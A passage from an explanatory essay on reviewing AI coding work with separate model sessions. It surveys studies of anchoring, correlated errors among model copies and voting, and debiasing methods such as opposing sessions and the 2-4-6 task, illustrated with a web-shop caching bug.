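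The value of the earlier score may not be the main cause. In a closer test, GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00 without the earlier score and attempt number, and 4.36 with them. It hardly mattered whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9. The model may have treated the text as one that had already failed. Because the attempt number and the earlier score appeared together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

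Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar problem with real messages that human reviewers had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when the prompt contained only the message and its context, but 11.3% when it also included the earlier review details and the wrong label, a relative reduction of 48%. In another 219 cases, the researchers deliberately supplied a wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Because every supplied label was wrong, these figures don't measure how much a correct earlier verdict would help.

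Instructions to disregard the earlier review had mixed results. With the instruction, GPT-4.1 was 74.4% accurate on the second group of messages whether or not it saw the wrong label. But the instruction didn't reduce the overall effect on its score for a summary. Requiring written reasoning increased that effect, and it was uncertain whether this helped with the messages. The researchers conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant review details out of the prompt.

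Anchoring may also have lowered the F1 of Song's weakest arrangement, the second self-review, which had the first review in context when the fresh session did not. Repeating the self-review without the first one in context would help separate the effect of anchoring from that of reviewing work in the session that produced it.

### What could reconcile the findings

These experiments test different abilities. To find an unknown fault in its patch, a model has to question its own work, but to accept a correct edit, it only has to recognise an improvement. A model may therefore overrate its own patch and still accept a specific correction. The edit also comes from the user, and the model's tendency to yield to users may offset any tendency to defend its original draft. Guey and Bougault didn't test that explanation, but it would fit both their null result and the bias in ratings.

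The studies also used different models. Tsui's largest effects occurred in models without extended reasoning, while Song used a much newer model. Better training may have removed much of the tendency to continue past an obvious error, but not necessarily the inflated ratings, which also occurred in reasoning models.

Another explanation is that the conversation contains information that helps a reviewer, so removing it makes the review worse. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) measured this effect with 47 software design documents, each containing nine planted defects. Fresh sessions of the same model reviewed every document, either alone or with a transcript of the conversation in which a user and an assistant had agreed on the design.

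| Type of defect | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| Agreed decision missing from the document | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| Conflict with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |

In one case, the user had asked for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document gave five minutes. A reviewer without the conversation could understand the design and still not notice the error. The near-zero figure in the last row is partly due to how Farrag chose the conflicts, rejecting any that reviewers could detect from the document alone. Missing decisions were not filtered this way, so that result is better evidence of how much reviewers miss without the conversation.

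The conversation made almost no difference to whether the reviewer found defects visible in the document. This doesn't contradict the idea that history biases a reviewer, because the reviewing session had neither written the document nor taken part in the conversation. Another session had written the transcript, and the prompt presented it as the reviewer's own earlier exchange. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that presenting text this way has little effect. Farrag's experiment therefore shows the value of the information in a conversation, not the effect of having produced the work.

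Song's results fit this explanation. His planted errors were mostly ones that a reviewer could look for in the work itself, so a reviewer in a fresh session had little need to see the conversation. In the web shop, though, the developer and the assistant might have agreed that new prices must appear within one minute. A reviewer would need to know about that agreement to recognize that a patch letting the cache keep prices for two minutes breaks it. The developer could give the new session a short list of agreed requirements and leave out the rest of the conversation, although Farrag didn't test such a list.

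A session's history can also narrow its search for errors. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a session that had spent 8.2 hours recreating a program called delta. When it resumed, 52 of its next 55 comparisons with the original program were of stored syntax-highlighting examples, and it passed no additional tests. Two fresh sessions that started from the same code compared 37 and 22 features in their first hour, against 6 for the resumed session, and passed 19 and 48 more tests. On two other projects, the original session kept improving, and a fresh one had an early lead of only about half a point. A new session may therefore help most when the old one is stuck on one part of the problem.

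Finally, a reviewer that doesn't see the conversation can still see the author's claims in the code comments and the description of the change. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that in a code-review test on Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition. A comment in the code and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour, which the code failed to implement. The reviewing agents rarely ran the code. If the web shop's patch includes the comment "fixes stale prices", a fresh reviewer can make the same mistake. A test that changes a price and loads the page would be a better check than reading the comment.

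## What agreement between copies of one model is worth

Suppose the developer of the web shop opens five blind sessions of the same model, gives each the code and the symptom, and all five name the lagging database as the cause. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate experts, because the sessions share weights, training data and usually a brief. If the training data contained few bugs caused by clock errors, all five may miss that cause, and isolating the sessions can't correct that.

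### Independent samples and independent errors

The software draws each token at random from probabilities that the model computes. For a fixed prompt c, one session's draw has no effect on another's:

p_θ(y₁, y₂ | c) = p_θ(y₁ | c) × p_θ(y₂ | c).

Fresh contexts therefore give independent samples. A vote over many questions also needs independent errors, meaning that one copy's mistake on a question doesn't make another copy more likely to get it wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. Each copy is wrong 50% of the time overall. But if one copy gets a question wrong, that question is probably a hard one, and the next copy will get it wrong 82% of the time.

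The two kinds of independence are easy to confuse. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, state that independent samples have zero correlation "by construction", so that N samples count as N votes. That is true for a single fixed prompt. They later measured both kinds of independence and got very different results.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into three parts:

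error = the model's overall bias + its extra error on this question + the random error of this draw.

On a given question, the random errors of two copies were essentially uncorrelated (between −0.010 and +0.032). Across questions, their full errors had a correlation of 0.906, because the copies shared the other two parts of the error. Averaging reduces only the random part, so teams of 30 copies reduced error by a median of just 1.7% compared with a single copy. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the copies had also been unbiased on every question.

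The correlation of 0.906 depends on the questions as well as the models. Questions that vary widely in difficulty will produce a higher correlation than a uniform set, so there is no reason to expect the same number in code review.

### The effective number of votes

Correlated votes are worth less than independent ones, and a standard formula from survey statistics gives the discount. If each of n copies is right with probability p and their average error correlation is r, the variance of the share that is right is

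p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r),

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. For independent votes, r is zero and only p(1 − p)/n remains. The number of independent votes with the same variance is therefore

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five votes correlated at r = 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.67, independent votes. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 1/r = 2. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a similar real case, in which five models classified software packages with a correlation of about 0.52 and were worth roughly 1.6 independent evaluations.

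The formula describes only how much the vote varies. How often the majority is right depends on how the errors are distributed.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose all copies of a model give the same wrong answer on 20% of questions with two possible answers, and on the rest each copy is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. One copy is right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of all questions. A majority of five is right on 94.2% of the questions without a shared error, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 94.2%, or about 75%. Adding copies can bring the 94.2% close to 100%, but overall accuracy can't exceed 80%.

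The error correlation in this example is 0.44, so five votes are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. But a majority of the five is right as often as a majority of five independent voters who are each right 64% of the time. The table shows that the two groups differ only with more votes. Its last column gives the results when every brief includes the developer's guess.

| Number of votes | Independent voters, each right 64% of the time | Copies with a shared error | The same copies with the guess in every brief |
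|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 63% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% | 71% |
| 25 | 93% | 80% | 74% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 74% |

For the last column, suppose every copy answers with the developer's guess on 30% of the questions, and the guess is right 60% of the time. All copies are wrong together on 26% of questions (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40%), up from 20%. A single copy's accuracy falls by only about one point because the guess is often right, but the limit for a large vote falls by six points, so testing one session at a time would miss most of the damage. If the guess were wrong on all of those questions, the limit would be 56%.

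Fortuna and Bertalanič's data show this effect. Some of their models ran with two versions of the prompt, and all the copies in a team got the same one. When the researchers measured errors on a question against the model's average over both versions, the correlation between teammates rose as high as 0.65. The prompts contained no hypothesis, so even ordinary differences between prompts can make copies err together.

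Shared errors can also make a unanimous vote less reliable than a split one. In the example without the guess, all five copies agree on the right answer on 26.2% of questions and on the wrong one on 20.0%, so a unanimous vote is right only 57% of the time, which is worse than a single copy. Any disagreement rules out a shared error on that question, and a four-to-one majority is right 98% of the time.

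Models rarely share all their errors, so unanimity is usually some evidence that they are right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time and divided ones 63.1%. But independent models of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong only about 0.02% of the time, compared with the actual 9.1%.

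Voting among copies can lower accuracy. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote of three runs of one Gemini model scored 77.4 on questions about videos, compared with 78.5 for a single call. The runs often made the same mistake, such as counting one person twice across two shots.

### Guarantees from repeated calls

Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, prove that repetition can make errors as rare as a user likes, under certain conditions. They consider tasks with a fixed prompt and an answer that a rule can check. Their central assumption is that calls in fresh contexts are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If each call is right with probability p, the probability that all N calls are wrong is

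(1 − p)^N.

If each call is right with probability p = 0.46 and the calls' errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 0.2%. At least one of the ten answers is therefore likely to be right, but the formula doesn't identify which, so the method also needs a *judge*, another model call that accepts or rejects each answer. Several judges can vote, and if their errors are also independent, the majority's error rate falls exponentially with the number of judges. With 17 judges that each accept 25% of wrong answers, a majority would accept only about 1.2% of them.

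The experiments used a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three prompts that asked for the sixth, seventh or eighth word of a sentence. The model answered correctly 46%, 33% and 59% of the time. Over 10,000 runs of the whole procedure, the failure rates matched the formulas. This supports the assumption that errors are independent across repeated calls on a fixed prompt, as do Fortuna and Bertalanič's near-zero correlations. The experiments did not test model judges, because the judge was a program that flipped the correct label at random 25% of the time. Its errors were independent by design, whereas a real model that reads the same persuasive wrong answer 17 times may accept it every time.

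The guarantee fails when a user applies it to many questions using the average p. In the shared-error example, the average is 0.64, which would mean all five calls fail on 0.36⁵ = 0.6% of questions. They actually all fail on 20%, because p is zero wherever the copies share the error. Rautenberg and Schippkus exclude such questions by requiring p to be above zero, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which questions those are.

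Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, a preprint marked as not peer reviewed, starts from shared errors instead. A generator produces an answer G, and an evaluator gives it a score S. T records whether the answer is right, and Z is a hidden variable for the kinds of question on which both tend to fail. Brilliant assumes that, once G and Z are known, the score has no further connection with T. It follows that

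I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The evaluator can't reveal more about whether the answer is right than the blind spot itself would, and the same limit applies to any number of evaluations combined. A second result doesn't need this assumption. If an evaluator accepts 99% of wrong answers, its approval can raise the odds that an answer is right by at most about 1%.

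The assumption about Z is hard to satisfy, because a reviewer normally reads the question too and can check the answer against it. Brilliant acknowledges that the limit doesn't apply when an evaluator can run tests or look up facts. The preprint's conclusion that repeated approvals carry no more information than one doesn't follow from the proof, since several noisy evaluations can reveal more about Z than one can. The preprint also claims that a fresh context "partially resets" the blind spot, which is plausible for errors that come from the conversation, such as those Tsui studied, but not for gaps in the model's knowledge.

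### Making copies of one model differ

Fortuna and Bertalanič tried two ways of making the copies less alike. Raising the *temperature*, which makes the choice of tokens more random, changed their teams' error by about 1% at most. A higher temperature increases the random part of each copy's error, which averaging then removes. Giving each copy a different prompt improved the teams, but the gain wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

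*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a similar attempt in a mathematics competition. Different voters received different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, in the hope that they would make different mistakes. This didn't work, and the paper attributes most of the variation in scores to the model's capability.

More reasoning may make wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched a reasoning mode on and off in models without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the probability that two independently drawn wrong answers were the same. Kohli found a related effect across different models, whose average error correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456 when they wrote out their reasoning. Turning on reasoning may therefore increase agreement among the sessions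 that are wrong, even if fewer of them are wrong.

### Whether a different model helps

Copies of one model may make the same errors because they share weights. Using another company's model helps, but less than one might expect, because companies train their models on similar text with similar methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. The rate was only 2.2 percentage points higher for models from the same company. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models agreeing more often on wrong answers.

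Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for the agreement accurate models would show by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Similarity also affected how models judged answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the test.

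*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. The table lists its results alongside those of Kohli and of Fortuna and Bertalanič. The last column applies the effective-votes formula to five votes at each correlation. The tasks differ, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

| Study | Pairs compared | Average error correlation | Worth of five votes |
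|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Copies of one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Different models | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| Kohli | Models from one company | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Kohli | Models from different companies | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three Gemini models | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 1.9 |

Replacing a copy with a different model clearly lowers the correlation between their errors, but choosing a model from another company lowers it only a little further. In forecasting, the correlation between different models can be even higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

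Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. For models with 92% accuracy, wrong keys on 3% of questions would produce a correlation of about 0.36 even if the models' real errors were independent. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had that accuracy and a correlation of 0.56. The researchers say they can't identify the cause. They tested the effect of random errors in the keys on ten weaker models, but a few wrong keys matter much less for those models.

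Errors are less correlated between models of very different ability, partly because the weaker models make more of them. In the same experiments, the correlation between a leading model and a small open one averaged only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3% with only 1.41 effective votes.

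Other studies also find that a mixed vote rarely beats the best model in it. Fortuna and Bertalanič's mixtures of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of those models, but none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than the best single-model team. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%. Finding the best model requires questions with known answers, so a mixed vote can still be sensible for a user who has none.

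Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, makes the best case for mixing models. Liu compared a majority vote over 12 solutions from Qwen3-235B with the most common answer from four models of different families, each of which solved the problem once. On 30 competition problems, Qwen's majority vote got 11 right and the mixed group got 17. The other models may have been better at these problems than Qwen, but Liu reports that the advantage remained when the models were matched for accuracy. On four-option science questions, Qwen scored 33.3% and the mixed group 35.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

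Liu's explanation turns on how many wrong answers are available. Let s be the probability that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer. The probability that all M models agree on it is then

s^M × P(all M models are wrong).

A two-way question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and models that are all wrong must agree. Models can be wrong in many ways on a competition problem, and all four never gave the same wrong answer to one. They did so on 3.0% of the science questions and 14.3% of a set of general-knowledge questions. This suggests the developer should ask each session for the specific fault and its location in the code. Five sessions that independently name the same faulty line are less likely to be wrong together than five that all choose the database over the cache.

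If the developer mixes models but runs five sessions of one and only one session each of two others, an error shared by the five will win the vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes holding a vote within each model family first, then giving each family one vote. This helps when the families differ in size and each is right more than half the time.

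## Giving a separate session the task of refuting the hypothesis

Copies of a model that all answer the same question tend to miss the same things. The developer can instead tell one session about the suspicion about the cache and ask it to prove that suspicion wrong. This session knows the hypothesis, so any protection against bias has to come from its instructions and from not having seen the earlier conversation. Long before language models, psychologists had studied two similar remedies in people: asking a person to think of reasons against their own view, and appointing somebody else to argue against it.

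### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments that correspond to Nickerson's two forms of confirmation bias. One examined how people weigh new evidence on social issues, and the other examined how they test an impression of somebody's personality. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, this reduced the bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

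A plausible reason is that "be fair" doesn't tell people what to do differently, and most already think they are being fair. "Consider the opposite" gives them a specific task. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer proposed a similar explanation for anchoring, in which an anchor brings to mind knowledge that agrees with it, and people recall other relevant knowledge when they look for reasons against the anchor. They found that even experts in a real-world setting were less affected by an anchor after listing arguments against it.

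In these studies, the person who held the view also looked for the objections. The equivalent for a language model is an extra instruction in the original session to look for objections.

### Appointed and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone appointed to argue against a group's favoured position. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as someone who sincerely disagrees, and describes two of her experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

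In the first, four people sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. Pretests had shown that participants would choose a low award, and everyone chose less than $150,000. The experimenters had scripted every message the participants received. For each participant, two of the other three members always agreed. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

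Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tested whether knowing the advocate's real view would help the group. Groups discussed a management problem over eight rounds with a dissenter who followed a script. In the three devil's advocate conditions, the group did not know the advocate's real view, knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the assigned argument, or knew that the advocate agreed with it. None of these conditions led participants to propose more or better solutions. A sincere dissenter with the same script did, although the only difference from the last condition was that nobody had asked the dissenter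 to play the role.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) measured one-sided searches for information, which is closer to the case of the assistant that opens only the cache code. It placed 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start and others had a dissenting minority, and some of each used a devil's advocate. Genuine disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search, though devil's advocacy may also have helped.

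An opposing session objects on instruction, as an appointed advocate does, but it may not have the same weakness. In Nemeth's experiments, sincere and appointed dissenters made the same arguments, so the difference in their effect came from what listeners knew about the person arguing. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a role-player, whom they can't persuade. Experiments on people can't show whether a model acting as arbiter would also discount assigned objections. Her experiments also counted thoughts and solutions, which doesn't show whether sincere dissent led to more correct decisions.

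The arbiter needs to know that a session was instructed to object, because an objection from such a session means less. If the developer hides the assignment to make the objections seem sincere, the arbiter can't take this into account.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

An opponent also has to choose informative tests, which people often fail to do. In Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, participants learned that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. They tried to find the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter told them whether each set fitted. Many people guess something like "numbers that go up by two" and test 8-10-12, which also fits the actual rule, any three numbers in increasing order.

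Wason compared how often participants chose tests that contradicted their current guess and tests that agreed with it:

I:C = number of incompatible tests / number of compatible tests.

A higher ratio means more attempts to prove the guess wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement. Their average ratio was 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the others. Most of the others continued after the wrong announcement, and 21 participants eventually found the rule.

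The psychologists Klayman and Ha later objected that a preference for compatible tests need not be a bias. Whether a compatible test can expose a wrong guess depends on how the guess relates to the true rule:

- If the guess is "goes up by two" and the rule is "increasing", the guess is too narrow. Every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so a compatible test can never expose the error. An incompatible one, such as 1-5-20, exposes it immediately.
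- If the guess is "increasing" and the rule is "goes up by two", the guess is too broad. Now 1-5-20 is a compatible test and exposes the error when the answer is no. The incompatible test 6-4-2 reveals nothing, since the guess and the rule both predict a no.

A low ratio is therefore a sign of bias mainly when guesses tend to be too narrow. Wason's choice of 2-4-6 encouraged narrow guesses.

### Language models on the same task

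Jhaveri and colleagues turned Wason's experiment into a test for language models. The model receives a triple that fits a hidden rule and guesses the rule. It then proposes another triple, learns whether that triple fits, and guesses again, for up to 45 turns, but is never told whether its guesses are right. The test has 80 episodes, made from 16 hidden rules in sets of four. Every starting triple fits all four rules in its set, so the model can't identify the rule from the starting triple. For example, 97, 73, 67 fits "all prime", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime".

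An episode succeeds if the model states the correct rule at any turn. A second model checks whether the stated rule means the same thing as the correct one. To calculate the I:C ratio, another model translates each guess into a short program, which checks whether the next triple fits the guess.

The researchers also tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people:

- *Dual-Goal* gives the model two rules to find. Triples that fit the hidden rule have the label DAX, and all others are MED. Instead of "yes" or "no", the feedback is "DAX" or "MED", so a triple that fails the original rule is an example of the other one.
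- *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to pick one feature of the example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature and test whether it still fits. It also tells the model to test triples that contradict its current idea.

The table gives the results for the ordinary prompt, Dual-Goal and Think-in-Opposites, in that order, and marks the runs in thinking mode.

| Model | Episodes solved | I:C ratio |
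|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 21% / 40% / 36% | 0.15 / 0.55 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 34% / 58% / 48% | 0.19 / 0.40 / 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 41% / 60% / 61% | 0.14 / 0.77 / 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, thinking | 35% / 50% / 46% | 0.32 / 0.61 / 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, thinking | 50% / 58% / 59% | 0.36 / 0.81 / 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 73% / 78% / 78% | 0.66 / 0.77 / 0.75 |
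| Qwen3-8B | 6% / 8% / 6% | 0.35 / 0.57 / 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% / 13% / 29% | 0.72 / 0.41 / 0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% / 10% / 36% | 0.50 / 0.46 / 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% / 20% / 38% | 0.37 / 0.53 / 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 11% / 14% / 16% | 0.25 / 0.34 / 0.17 |

With the ordinary prompt, every model chose more compatible tests than incompatible ones. Jhaveri and colleagues count eleven models, but they count three Qwen3 models twice, once with thinking and once without, so there are eight distinct models.

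The special prompts reportedly raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the six thinking runs, averaged over both prompts. Across all eleven runs, the average rose from about 32% to 39%. The improvement was statistically significant for the thinking models and mixed for the others.

Dual-Goal lowered the success rate of three models without thinking. Llama's fell by about one point, Qwen3-14B's from 22.5% to 12.5%, and Qwen3-32B's from 32.5% to 10%. More than half of Qwen3-32B's loss came before it had tested anything, because its first guess was right in 22.5% of episodes with the ordinary prompt and 10% with Dual-Goal. It solved no more episodes after the first guess under Dual-Goal. Stating two rules at once seems to have made the task harder for a model that couldn't reason in writing.

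The I:C ratio explains only part of the variation in success. With thinking turned on, all three Qwen3 models succeeded more often, but their ratios fell. QwQ-32B's success rate rose nine points with Think-in-Opposites, but its ratio hardly changed. Think-in-Opposites also includes an instruction to run contradictory tests, so a higher ratio may show only that the model followed instructions.

Klayman and Ha's objection applies here too. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, which is true of "at least one odd number". But three of the 16 rules (all primes, all cubes and all numbers ending in 1) each fit fewer than 0.3% of the possible triples. When the hidden rule is one of these, a compatible test can easily expose a guess that is too broad.

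All these gains came in runs where a single conversation contained the model's guesses, tests and results, although the software removed a thinking model's written reasoning between turns. The experiment is therefore good evidence for asking a model to look for counterexamples, at least if it can reason first, but it doesn't show that a separate session would do this better.

A model can also learn the habit through fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tests that it had chosen under Think-in-Opposites, then gave it competition mathematics problems with up to five retries after a wrong answer. It eventually solved 60% of one set, compared with 33% for the original model. The gain for Qwen3-32B was small and could be due to chance.

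Other instructions against bias have less consistent effects. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on three models. The instructions improved scores by 40.5% on a measure of ignoring the order of answer options, but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgement tasks such as resisting an anchor. A developer can't assume that an instruction that corrects one bias will correct another.

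### How to set up an opposing session

For the web shop, the process could have four steps:

1. The developer states the hypothesis in a form that could turn out to be false, such as "Customers see old prices because the cache keeps copies for ten minutes after an update." A claim that the cache is "somehow involved" would be too vague to test.
2. The opposing session receives this claim, the symptom, the code and the logs, with permission to run tests. It doesn't receive the earlier conversation, the arguments for the claim or any indication of who believes it.
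3. It looks for a result that would be unlikely if the claim were true. It reports every test it ran, including those that the claim passed.
4. The arbiter receives the claim, the full report with the test output, and the instructions that the opponent had. If possible, it repeats the decisive test.

The session trying to refute the hypothesis doesn't get the arguments for it, because it might spend its time attacking those arguments instead of the hypothesis itself. If the hypothesis is that a cache is causing a bug, for example, finding a flaw in an argument for it doesn't show that the cache is working correctly.

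The instructions for the separate session have to define what counts as a refutation. For example, a developer might think a cache is causing customers to see old prices. If customers still see old prices with the cache switched off, the claim is wrong, or at least the cache isn't the only cause. If a lagging database would explain the old prices equally well, the developer should be less confident but hasn't yet ruled out the cache. An objection that nobody has checked the cache settings shows only that there is more to check.

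The opponent should check both cases that the claim covers and cases that it doesn't, as Klayman and Ha's argument suggests. The claim "the cache causes all the stale prices" may be too broad, so the opponent should look for a stale page that bypassed the cache. The claim "only T-shirt pages show stale prices" may be too narrow, so the opponent should check other products.

The opponent also has to be able to report that it failed to refute the hypothesis. If it switches off the cache and the old prices disappear, that supports the hypothesis, because the test could have refuted it. If the instructions demand an objection, the arbiter never learns that a serious attempt to refute the claim failed.

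The developer can also ask the opponent to propose another cause. Management researchers call this *dialectical inquiry*, as distinct from devil's advocacy, which only attacks the existing proposal. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two in 25 groups working on a planning task. The devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer to make their plans. For a bug, naming the database as a rival cause helps the opponent find a test that distinguishes the two explanations. However, the opponent may then look for evidence that the database is at fault, which would be a new confirmation bias.

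### When an opponent objects too often

Suppose the arbiter is 70% confident that the cache is at fault. The opponent objects to 80% of false hypotheses, but also to 50% of true ones. When it objects, Bayes' rule gives

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.5 / 0.8) ≈ 1.46, which is a probability of about 59%.

The objection should make the arbiter less confident, but the cache is still the more likely cause. If the opponent finds no objection, the probability that the cache is the cause rises to about 85%.

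*Overcorrection* happens when the arbiter gives an objection more weight than this. In the extreme case, it rejects every hypothesis that the opponent objects to. If 70% of the hypotheses are true, this arbiter wrongly rejects half of those, and its accuracy is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 59%.

Accepting every hypothesis without consulting an opponent would give 70%. Testing the opponent only on false hypotheses would hide this loss.

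The table again starts from 70% confidence and compares this opponent with two others. The second opponent objects to everything, and the third may object only if a test has contradicted the hypothesis. The third opponent's figures are invented to show the effect of that rule.

| Objects to true / false hypotheses | Confidence after an objection | Confidence without an objection | Accuracy if every objection means rejection |
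|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 80% | 59% | 85% | 59% |
| 100% / 100% | 70% | never happens | 30% |
| 10% / 60% | 28% | 84% | 81% |

The arbiter learns nothing from the fact that the second opponent objected, because it would have objected whether or not the hypothesis was true. The objection may still be useful if it includes a test result or a line of code that the arbiter can check.

The third opponent catches fewer false hypotheses than the first, but it is much more useful because it rarely objects to true ones. At a starting confidence of 70%, an objection from an opponent that objects to 80% of false hypotheses should reverse the verdict only if that opponent objects to fewer than about 34% of true ones.

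A developer can estimate these rates from old bugs with known causes, giving the opponent the true cause for some bugs and a plausible false cause for others. Twenty of each would be enough to detect an opponent that objects to nearly everything, but the estimates would be imprecise, since a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points.

If the arbiter has already agreed with the developer, overcorrection may be a smaller danger than dismissing a sound objection.

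### One opponent or a matched pair

Another way to interpret an objection is to see how strong a case the same model can make for the other side. In a matched pair, one session argues that the cache is at fault and another argues that it isn't. Both get the same evidence, length limit and instructions, except for the side they argue. Neither is told about the other, so, unlike in a debate, neither can answer or copy the other's arguments. The arbiter reads both reports in random order, in case the order affects its verdict.

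Suppose the opponent produces a convincing case against 80% of false hypotheses and 50% of true ones, as before. The supporter is its mirror image and produces a convincing case for 80% of true hypotheses and 50% of false ones. If their successes are independent once the truth of the hypothesis is fixed, a starting confidence of 70% changes as follows:

| Convincing cases | New confidence | How often this happens |
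|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 70% | 40% |
| Supporter only | 90% | 31% |
| Opponent only | 37% | 19% |
| Neither side | 70% | 10% |

When both sessions make a convincing case, the arbiter learns that the model can argue either side and should keep its original view. An arbiter that accepts the hypothesis whenever its confidence is above 50% is right 75% of the time when it hears both sessions. If it hears only the opponent, it never has reason to reverse its verdict, so its accuracy stays at 70%.

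Two copies of one model are unlikely to be this independent, so the real gain would probably be smaller. If the same evidence misleads both, the arbiter could become confident in the wrong answer.

A pair also requires an extra session, and it frames the question as a choice between two answers. If the real cause is the clock error, both reports may cover only the cache and the database. Blind sessions that look for causes are better at finding one that nobody has suggested.

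Using a single opposing session makes more sense if another session has already argued for the hypothesis. In the web shop example, the main session's explanation of why the cache is at fault can be the supporting case. The two reports are written under different conditions, though, because the main session has already read the developer's suspicion and may have spent hours working on the cache.

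### Several personas in one model

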